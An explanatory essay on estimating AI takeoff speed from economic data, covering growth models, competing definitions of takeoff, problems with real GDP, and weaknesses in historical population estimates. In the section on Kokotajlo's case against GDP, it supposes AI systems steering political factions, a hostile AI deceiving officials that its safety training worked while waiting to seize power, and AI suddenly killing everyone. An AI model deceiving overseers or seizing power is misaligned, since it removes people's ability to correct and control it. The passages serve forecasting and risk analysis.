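# Estimating AI takeoff speed from economic data

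## Growth rates, growth models and the takeoff question

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to transformative AI, which changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens, measured by AI capabilities or economic output. Some forecasters expect it to take decades and others expect months. Both groups base their arguments on historical growth rates and the models economists have built to explain them.

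### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Most of the argument concerns gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The equivalent for one country is gross domestic product (GDP). Both count value added, so a baker contributes the price of the bread minus the price of the flour, which is already counted in the miller's output.

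Adding up GDP across countries and comparing it across centuries requires a common unit. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses international dollars. One international dollar buys, in any country and any year, what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. World Bank figures in this unit go back only to 1990. For earlier years, Our World in Data works backwards from the 1990 level, using growth rates from one historical database back to 1820 and from another back to the year 1. The figure for the year 1000 therefore depends on the 1990 figure and on the estimated growth rates for all the years in between.

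The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Part of this growth comes from population growth. Since 2000, gross world product (GWP) has risen by about 3.4% a year and output per person by about 2.2%.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become large differences in the result. The doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, makes this easier to see. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, uses a quick rule: a quantity that doubles every T years grows by about 70/T percent a year. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, which by this rule is 35% a year. (With once-a-year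 compounding the exact figure is 41%. The rule is accurate only for small rates.)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

If population stays the same, the last column also shows how many times richer the average person becomes. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting from that column, by deciding how much richer the world will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Someone who thinks that incomes will double is predicting average growth of 4.7% a year. A tenfold rise requires 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make it a hundredfold rise. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires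 a little over 6% a year for the remaining ten.

The lower half of the table lists growth forecasts by people who work on AI. Moll and Imas attribute a forecast of 10 to 15% a year to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and one of 30% or more to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100% a year.

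In this literature, "explosive growth" means growth of more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it more precisely as GWP in a given year exceeding 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This definition excludes recoveries. An economy that falls from 100 to 60 in a disaster and climbs back to 90 the next year has grown by 50%, but the growth isn't explosive because output is still below its earlier peak.

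### Three shapes of growth

A single growth rate describes one moment, so a forecast also needs a rule for how the rate changes. Three such rules are common. In each formula below, Y is output, k is a positive constant, and dY/dt is the increase in output per unit of time.

Exponential growth follows dY/dt = kY. Y increases at a speed proportional to its level, so its percentage growth rate stays at k and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

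Hyperbolic growth follows dY/dt = kY^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero. The percentage growth rate is kY^ε, which rises as the economy gets bigger. If ε = 1 and an economy now grows at 3% a year, it will grow at 6% once it has doubled and at 12% once it has doubled again. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8, and the next about 4. Because each takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into about 33 years, and output in the equation becomes infinite at that date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No economy can produce infinite output, so the sensible reading is that the equation stops holding some time before then.

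Logistic, or S-shaped, growth follows dY/dt = kY(1 − Y/L), where Y is output and L is its ceiling. The percentage growth rate is close to k while output is tiny compared with L, falls to half of k when output reaches half the ceiling, and approaches zero as output nears the ceiling. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so early data contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

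A growth rate that keeps rising (superexponential growth) does not by itself imply a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a narrow range of growth equations between the exponential and the hyperbolic. For instance, if the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of output, output eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Fitting a power of output to accelerating data excludes this range through the choice of formula, regardless of the data.

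### Fitted curves and structural models

A forecaster can use growth data in two ways. One is to choose a family of curves, fit its constants to the series, and extend the fitted curve. The other is to describe what produces output and how each factor changes over time, then derive the curve from that description. Economists call this kind of description a structural growth model.

David Roodman, in a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates the difference with forecasts from the coronavirus pandemic. One prominent model took the hump-shaped course of the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, fitted the early part of the hump to American data and projected the rest. Critics objected that the model did not represent how the virus passes from person to person. A fitted curve may forecast well for a while, but it gives no way to know when it will stop working. A structural model lets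 one change a single link, such as who or what does the work, and follow the consequences, but every link is an assumption that somebody can dispute.

The usual inputs to a growth model are labour, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology (ideas about how to make things). Some models add human capital (skills). An input is endogenous if the model explains how it changes, and exogenous if the modeller takes its path from an outside source, such as a United Nations population projection. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that making more inputs endogenous lets a model explain more but also makes it more debatable.

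Ideas differ from other inputs because any number of workers can use the same discovery at once, whereas a million workers who each need a computer need a million computers. Roodman illustrates the effect with a toy economy that starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest the output and double every input. Doubling the workers, skills and machines would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36, which means growth is accelerating. If technology stays fixed at one unit and everything else is the same, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth. Whether growth accelerates or stays exponential therefore depends on whether output feeds back into ideas.

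The standard textbook model, developed by Robert Solow, avoids acceleration by making labour and technology exogenous. Capital alone cannot sustain growth in it, because each extra machine adds less without extra workers to run it. Long-run growth therefore depends on the growth rates the modeller assumes for labour and technology. Roodman points out that this builds steady growth into the model.

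Total factor productivity (TFP) matters in almost every such model. It is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If a bakery takes on 10% more bakers, buys 10% more ovens and flour, and sells 15% more bread, the extra inputs account for 10 points of the growth. The remaining 5 or so are TFP, perhaps from a better recipe or a better rota. For the United States since the 1950s, Jones attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in output per person to TFP, 0.5 to education and 0.2 to a larger share of the population being in work. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes measurement error.

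The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. For cars and drivers in a taxi firm, it is close to zero. The firm would not run more cars per driver if cars became cheaper, and any cars it added without hiring drivers would sit unused. For human drivers and self-driving software, the elasticity could be very high. When the elasticity is above one, an abundant input can keep raising output by itself, but when it is below one, the scarce input limits total output.

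Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post about a new article by Jones, applies this to software, which is about 2% of the American economy. Free and unlimited software would raise output by only a limited amount, because people would still need everything else. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over twenty years, that is less than one extra percentage point of growth a year. The figure depends on assumptions about what AI can replace, and most disagreement among economists about AI and growth is about such assumptions.

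### Ten thousand years of acceleration, a century of steadiness

Each side can find support in the historical record. By the estimates Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, GWP doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years respectively. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the next took about five hundred. Simply extrapolating this pattern gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades.

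Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and in the United States the growth rate has been nearly constant since 1870. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without changing this trend. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

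These facts don't contradict each other, because one is about total output and the other is about output per person at the frontier. But forecasters draw opposite conclusions from them. In what Davidson calls the standard story, recent data are the best guide to future growth, and output per person keeps growing at about 2% a year, perhaps somewhat faster or slower. In the explosive growth story, the long acceleration is the real pattern and the past century is an interruption. Davidson adds an "ignorance story" for people who trust neither. It holds that growth has risen a great deal before and nobody fully understands why, so it would be odd to rule out another rise.

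One theory fits both facts. For most of history, there was a feedback loop in which more output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as they became better off, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth levelled off. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, then more output would pay for more AI systems, and the feedback loop could start again. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible on these grounds, though far from certain.

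Jones accepts most of this theory but is more cautious about its implications. A new general-purpose technology every few decades may be what kept growth at 2%, in which case AI might only postpone a slowdown. Much of the past century's growth also came from sources that must run out, such as longer schooling and a rising share of income spent on research. He estimates that the lasting part of growth is about 0.3% a year.

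The century of steady growth is good evidence about technologies that automate some tasks and leave others to people. It is much weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all tasks, because no such machines have existed. The earlier, long acceleration in growth depended on a feedback loop that is not operating now, so extrapolating it cannot tell us when growth will next jump.

Some of the apparent disagreement is only about dates. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, but they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century. A person could hold both views, though neither fits easily with an economy that doubles every year in the 2030s.

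### Why speed matters, and how a forecaster proceeds

People who ask about takeoff speed mostly want to know how much warning the world will get. If growth climbed from 3% to 30% over thirty years, governments would see it in the statistics early and have time to replace policies that failed. If the climb took one year, the annual figures would come out after it was over. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems that very rapid progress could bring, including new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI, and argues that people cannot always leave such problems for future AI systems to solve. If so, some of the preparation has to happen before takeoff, and the speed of takeoff affects how much of the rest can safely wait.

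To estimate takeoff speed, a forecaster first decides what to measure, and then how far to trust the historical record. The next step is to fit an accelerating growth curve to that record and compare it with rival descriptions of the same data. The forecaster then models automation, both by machines that replace workers and by machines that do research, and asks how reliable those models are far outside the range in which they have been tested. Current data help to check which path the economy is following. Finally, the forecaster combines several models, which will disagree, into one forecast.

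## Deciding what takeoff speed is to measure

Two forecasters who agree about every event of the coming decades can still disagree about takeoff speed if they measure it between different events. The best-known definitions use calendar time, world output and the share of human work that AI could do.

### Calendar time, doublings and tasks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the calendar time between human-level AI and AI far above human level. According to the research group AI Impacts, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his fast takeoff minutes to days. The arrival of either level of AI is not easy to date, because a system can beat every human at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy.

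The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that requires only output statistics. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. He expects the same pattern earlier, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19% a year, and the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

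Whether a takeoff counts as "slow" depends on the definition. An economy that doubles in four years and then again in one has had a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but Bostrom would call a five-year takeoff moderate.

Tom Davidson starts from what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, the clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when that share reaches 100%. Several of these words have special meanings:

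- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. It includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the turning of the wrench.
- The percentages weight each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends 10 of her 40 weekly hours drafting documents, while a clerk earns $25 an hour and drafts for 20 of his 40. Drafting brings in $1,500 of their combined $5,000, so in an economy of these two it counts as 30% of tasks.
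- AI can "readily" do a task if firms would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to software and working practices, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority.
- To automate a task, AI also needs enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only once it could write more than a billion equally useful ones.

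Fixing the weights at 2020 values keeps the measure from shifting as AI makes some tasks cheap, but it gives no weight to work that nobody did in 2020.

The measured speed also depends on whose tasks one counts. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives two sets of probabilities, both on the assumption that AI will be able to do essentially all cognitive tasks by 2100.

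| Time from 20% to 100% | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Both columns describe the same expected future. Davidson thinks AI will automate AI research earlier than other work. By the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it would be doing more than 20% of AI research, and progress would already have sped up. Measuring takeoff from that point therefore leaves out the slower early years.

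### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's task measure describes capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Christiano's test describes impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. For economic impact, Davidson would start measuring takeoff when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to gross world product.

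A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in one year, but licensing laws and a shortage of robots keep it out of most workplaces, and these barriers ease only over the next thirty years. Capability takeoff then takes one year, while impact takeoff takes decades. Now suppose the same rise in capability takes ten years, and firms need years to adopt the early systems but only weeks to adopt the later ones. The effects of those ten years of progress then arrive close together, so impact takeoff is faster than capability takeoff.

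Davidson thinks impact is probably the more important of the two and also the harder to forecast, because more things influence it. He measures it with GDP in two ways.

One measure of takeoff speed is the ratio between successive doubling times of gross world product (GWP). If GWP doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. His best guess is that the transition will include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, after which the ratios will settle slightly below 2. He puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

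The other measure of takeoff speed is the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. World growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and last averaged more than 5% over five years in 1974, so sustained growth of 5% would suggest something unusual, unless the world was recovering from a war or disaster. At 20%, Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up with events. This measure is in years, which are easier to picture than ratios, but another forecaster could just as reasonably choose thresholds of 6% and 30%.

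### The doubling test with numbers

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows quickly, it barely affects total GDP until shortly before it dominates. Technical progress could therefore be gradual while GDP appears to jump.

Christiano replied that AI output tripling every year is roughly the boundary between gradual and sharp takeoff. If AI can do anything people do, total output is AI output plus human output. With yearly tripling, the total first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which already doubles the total, even before counting any growth in human output.

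A fuller example shows how the test works on either side of that boundary. An ordinary economy, H, starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year. An automated sector, A, starts at 1 and multiplies by g every year. A one-year doubling begins when next year's total will be twice this year's:

1.03H + gA = 2(H + A), which gives A/H = 0.97/(g − 2).

If g is 2.5, the doubling begins when the automated sector is 1.94 times the size of the ordinary economy. The ratio A/H starts at 0.01 and multiplies by 2.5/1.03, or 2.43, each year, so it reaches 1.94 after ln(194)/ln(2.43) = 5.9 years. If g is 4, the automated sector needs to be only 0.485 times the size of the ordinary economy, which takes 2.9 years.

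| | Automated sector multiplies by 2.5 a year | Automated sector multiplies by 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| First one-year doubling begins | Year 5.9 | Year 2.9 |
| Ordinary economy at that date | 119 | 109 |
| Automated sector at that date | 231 | 53 |
| Total | 350 | 162 |
| Total four years earlier | 112 | 97 |
| Growth over those four years | 3.1 times | 1.7 times |

In the right-hand column, the four years begin about a year before the example does, so the calculation extends both sectors backwards at the same growth rates. Growth accelerates throughout, so if output has not doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling, it has not doubled in any earlier four-year interval. Takeoff is gradual when the sector multiplies by 2.5 and sharp when it multiplies by 4. With the ordinary economy growing at 3%, the boundary is a factor of about 3.2.

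In this model, the current size of the AI industry helps to date takeoff, but we need the growth rate of AI output to classify it. An automated sector that starts at 0.01 instead of 1 reaches each stage a few years later, but its growth over the four years before the doubling is the same.

In each case, the automated sector grows by a constant factor every year, with no breakthrough. In the sharp case, it makes up only 3% of output two years before the doubling begins, which illustrates the point *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes about GDP. On Davidson's measure, growth takes 2.5 years to rise from 5% to 20% in the gradual case and 1.6 years in the sharp one, a difference that hardly justifies the opposite labels the yes-or-no test gives them. If the automated sector only doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year, so the test cannot be applied.

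Christiano put the chance of a sharp takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In his reply to the post on slow takeoffs, he raised this to 40–50%, almost all of it on cases close to the boundary. He thought the economic output of AI was then more than tripling each year, but expected several things to slow its growth. People and AI may produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, which would spread the gains over more years. He also expected capital to grow more slowly than the number of AI systems, and thought investment could not keep rising at its recent pace.

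Christiano also thought the measured takeoff speed could depend on how AI's work is priced. Most AI systems might work on improving AI, and the value of that work is hard to determine. If that work is valued at what AI researchers earn, which he expected to be at least ten times the typical wage, AI output becomes large sooner and takeoff looks more gradual.

### The case against output

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the most thorough case against GDP as a measure of takeoff in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that planners should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but each requires its own set of capabilities and follows them after its own delay, so there is no particular reason for the two to happen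 at the same time.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before economic growth accelerates. To speed up the whole economy, AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a system that steers a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. Seizing power can also be quicker than building new products and factories, which takes years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival powers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. An AI system with hostile aims might even be able to wait instead of seizing power, if it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked at a time when many respected people were already saying so.

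His historical parallel is European colonial expansion. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but GWP growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. The parallel is imperfect, because Britain's population was already growing unusually fast before 1700, and someone watching national figures might have noticed this.

Kokotajlo would define slower takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return:

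- There are smaller AI failures from which people can learn.
- The leading AI systems differ from one another.
- Many people are worried about the risk.
- Several projects share the lead.
- The world is already changing in strange ways.

He then describes two futures in which this definition and Christiano's test give opposite answers. In the first, profitable AI products and several alarming failures put everyone on guard for years, but the products spread so slowly that growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. This is a fast takeoff on the output test, despite the years of warning. In the second, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy, so GWP still doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This is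 a gradual takeoff on the output test, although people lost control almost at the beginning.

These stories show that the dates can differ, but not how likely that is, and Kokotajlo accepts that growth might accelerate first. His own definition is hard to score, and he admits that making it precise would take work. He still prefers it to definitions that would be easier to make precise, because it describes what he thinks matters.

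Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, holds a more extreme view. In a debate with Christiano, he said he expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Regulation limits output in some industries. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it. Planning law similarly limits house-building. Better AI would not raise output much in such industries unless it was powerful enough to get around governments, and Yudkowsky thinks AI that powerful would already be lethal.

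The other reason is that small technical differences can have huge effects. The chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons, but grows exponentially if each produces 1.001. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the inference that because a slightly worse AI came first, a slightly smaller economic effect did too.

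### Why Christiano uses output anyway

That inference is the core of Christiano's argument. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, he expects someone to build a slightly worse one that brings almost as much growth and military power. He treats output as an indicator of wider change. If an economy grows at 50% a year, many other things must be changing too, including the balance of military power, and people are likely to notice.

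In the debate he described a crossover point at which AI contributes as much as people do. The time AI then takes to double its contribution is an estimate of takeoff speed, which he put at about a year, not weeks. He argued that if a system could improve itself beyond control in a day, an earlier one would already have done so in a month. He also doubted that regulators everywhere would block factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres all at once. By the end he expected trillions of dollars of AI revenue and investment, and he thought it very likely that GWP would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

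Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. But he and Christiano struggled to turn their disagreement into a bet, because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. Forecasters who use growth data face the same problem. A few years of 10 or 20% growth would be strong evidence for gradual takeoff. But ordinary growth is consistent with a sharp takeoff that has yet to happen, a gradual one that has yet to start, and no takeoff at all.

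Davidson also gives a practical reason to measure output. He expects growth without advanced AI to stay steady or slow, so if growth accelerates and nobody can find another compelling cause, AI is probably responsible. He still relies mainly on capability measures, because GDP lags behind capabilities and a shortage of physical capital could limit it no matter how many AI systems were running. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if machines and technology stay fixed.

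### What real GDP growth measures

Both sides of that debate treat output as a quantity that statisticians can count. But nobody can add loaves of bread to haircuts. Real growth is an average of the growth rates of all the different goods, with each good weighted by its share of spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + σ₃g₃ + …

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is its share of total spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending and people consume 1% more of it, real growth rises by 0.2 percentage points.

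The choice of weights matters most when a good becomes almost free. Suppose people always spend 10 of their 100 dollars on computing and 90 on everything else. Over twenty years the price of computing falls to a thousandth of what it was, so they get a thousand times as much of it, while the quantity of everything else stays the same. At the old prices, the old basket is worth 100 dollars and the new one 10,090, so output has grown to about 101 times its old level. At the new prices, the old basket is worth 90.01 dollars and the new one 100, so output has risen by only 11%. If statisticians update the weights continuously, output has about doubled, since 1,000 to the power of 0.1 is about 2.

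American statisticians switched from fixed prices to this kind of updating, called chaining, in 1996, as Wentworth notes in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*. In his view, real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised, because those it has become cheap and lose their weight in the total. He thinks the GDP curve would still look smooth after an enormous jump in AI. The computing example supports a weaker version of this view. The revolution in computing almost disappears when recent prices are held fixed, but it accounts for the whole doubling under chaining. It would fade from the chained figures only if people spent a shrinking share of their money on computing.

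New goods are also hard to measure. When a product first appears, statisticians record what people pay for it but not the extra they would have been willing to pay, and for a free product they record nothing. Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, propose a measure that includes this missing value. They estimated what goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras were worth by running experiments in which people made real choices about giving them up.

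The economist Philip Trammell thinks that even perfect surveys would not make real GDP a reliable measure of welfare. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) shows that real GDP tracks welfare reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and the rich divide their spending exactly as the poor do. The second condition does not hold, since a billionaire spends a far smaller share on food than a hungry person does.

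To illustrate the problem, he imagines an economy that produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, since they have as much food as before and music too. But as they fill up on food, they spend a larger share of their money on music. When music takes half of spending, real GDP grows by 3% a year, and when it takes 90%, by 1.4%. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls further. The economy then has exactly the food it would have had without the quartets but a lower real GDP, because real GDP depends on what the economy produced along the way as well as on what it produces now.

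Trammell's most striking model has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free at a different date. Until then, a good's price equals the time left, so a good that will be free in half a period costs 0.5. Nobody can get more than a fixed amount of satisfaction from any one good. People consume unlimited amounts of everything already free and spend their money on the goods that will be free soonest. Let i be the time left until a particular good is free. With the budget Trammell chooses, people buy −ln(i) units of it if i is below 1 and none otherwise. Its share of spending is then −4i·ln(i), and its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i·ln(i)). The product of the two is exactly 4 for every good that people are paying for, so real growth is always 4 per period. If a period is a century, that is 4% a year.

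In this model, productivity in each good approaches infinity, yet GDP growth stays constant. Books are a partial real-world example. Anyone with a computer can have as many free copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, and readers spend their money on new books.

Trammell thinks that if machines can make everything, including more machines, growth millions of times faster than today's is a natural central case. But he gives about even odds that measured growth will never exceed ten times its present rate. This is partly because some things, such as beaches and historical artefacts, are in fixed supply, and partly because new goods may keep drawing spending away from whatever has become abundant.

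Trammell accepts that GDP follows prosperity closely across countries in the same year, and across good and bad years within a decade. But the link is weak across possible futures, which are what a forecaster compares when choosing between a gradual and a sharp takeoff.

### Matching the measure to the question

Output is the right measure for a finance ministry that wants to know how much time it will have to adjust taxes and benefits, and the time from 5% to 20% growth is easier to plan around than a yes-or-no test. Safety researchers want to know how long they will be able to study AI systems that resemble dangerous ones but cannot yet do catastrophic harm. Davidson's task measure comes closer to capturing this, although he concedes that nobody can yet calculate it from published statistics. Kokotajlo's conditions are more relevant than either measure to the danger of losing control, but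 someone has to judge case by case whether they are met.

Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how fast civilisation is consuming the resources within its reach. He also grants that real GDP growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world will seem to change, if people's spending roughly follows their attention.

Only output has a long historical record. Nothing comparable to the GWP estimates exists for the share of cognitive tasks that machines can do. Estimates of takeoff speed from economic data are therefore estimates of impact takeoff. Drawing conclusions about capability from them requires a further argument about how long new abilities take to affect output.

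## Judging the historical record

Estimates of gross world product (GWP) go back twelve thousand years, but nobody measured output for almost all of that time. For years before about 1800, researchers multiply estimates of world population and income per person. Both estimates involve guesswork, and a forecaster needs to know how much before fitting a curve to the resulting GWP figures.

### Population times subsistence

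Roodman's series for Open Philanthropy starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people who each produce $400 worth of goods a year, in 1990 dollars, which makes gross world product (GWP) $1.6 billion. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Roodman starts then partly because figures for earlier dates are even more conjectural.

For later dates, some income figures are based on estimates of how much grain people consumed. The magazine Asterisk traces one figure for the year 1 to consumption equivalent to 680 kilograms of wheat a year. If subsistence takes 390 kilograms and is worth $400, then 680 kilograms is worth about $700.

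In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014), the economist Bradford DeLong instead infers income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person. DeLong assumes that the same relation held earlier. Population grew by about 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so income per person would have been only about $80 above the level at which population stops growing.

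Some physical evidence supports the low estimates of ancient incomes. Populations with plenty of food can grow by 2.5% a year, so something must have slowed the growth of ancient ones. Men in preindustrial societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today, and heights show no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and industrialisation.

If income per person hardly changed before 1500, the early GWP series is little more than the population series multiplied by a constant, so finding the same pattern in both is not independent evidence for it.

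The choice of goods matters more for recent growth. In one version of his series, DeLong multiplies the rise in income since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods, an adjustment he calls somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over that period. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts uses the version without the adjustment and says it had not analysed DeLong's estimates in depth.

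### One atlas behind many series

Most long-run population series depend heavily on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) traces this dependence. Michael Kremer, whose 1993 paper argues that growth has risen in proportion to population, took most of his figures from the atlas, and DeLong took his from Kremer. Maddison used the atlas extensively for dates before 1500, and Our World in Data still uses Maddison's work for the early part of its GDP series. DeLong notes that nearly all the long-run population estimates he found are close together, but that this does not make them correct.

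*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. The sound way to estimate an early population is to start from a good census and work backwards, adding deaths and net emigration and subtracting births. Historians did this for England, from the 1841 census back to 1541, and most of the work was reconstructing the counts of births and deaths.

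Few countries have such counts. McEvedy and Jones give population figures for Burma from 400 BCE, but the earliest evidence they cite is a survey of houses in 1783. They filled many gaps with round numbers and smooth growth. In their figures, England gains 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 in the next fifty years. About a third of their countries have identical growth between the years 1 and 1000. Newberry found that they reasoned partly from the population density of gorillas for the period before 10,000 BCE.

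Adding more countries or dates will not average out these errors, because many of the figures rest on the same assumptions. Some of those assumptions are about growth itself. For example, McEvedy and Jones defended their low figure for the year 1 by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted.

Kremer's figures for dates before 10,000 BCE come from an older estimate by Edward Deevey, and they have a similar problem. Birchenall (2007) writes in *Population and Technology* that Deevey assumed people had occupied ever more land, ever more densely, for a million years, and argues that these assumptions by themselves make the estimated growth rate rise. A theory of accelerating growth may then fit the figures well only because Deevey assumed something like it.

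### Changing one figure

The low figure for the year 1 has a large effect on the apparent history of growth. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average annual growth rate between two dates is the natural log of the population ratio divided by the number of years. For the first interval this is ln(170/4)/10,000, or 0.037%. The table shows how the growth rates change if the year 1 figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and the other two are right.

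| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 CE | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% (doubling in 2,070 years) | 0.088% (790 years) | 2.6 |
| 170 million | 0.037% (1,850 years) | 0.061% (1,130 years) | 1.6 |
| 255 million | 0.042% (1,670 years) | 0.034% (2,030 years) | 0.8 |

The growth rate more than doubles between the two periods if we use the lowest figure for the population in the year 1, but it falls if we use the highest. The two rates are equal if that population was about 231 million.

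An error of this size is quite possible. The U.S. Census Bureau lists seven estimates or ranges for the year 1, from 170 to 400 million. Four of them are entirely above 231 million, and one is exactly 255 million. A full comparison would also use each author's own figure for 1500. Regional estimates differ even more. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates for the Roman empire under Augustus differ by a factor of three, although some Roman census figures survive, and those for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty.

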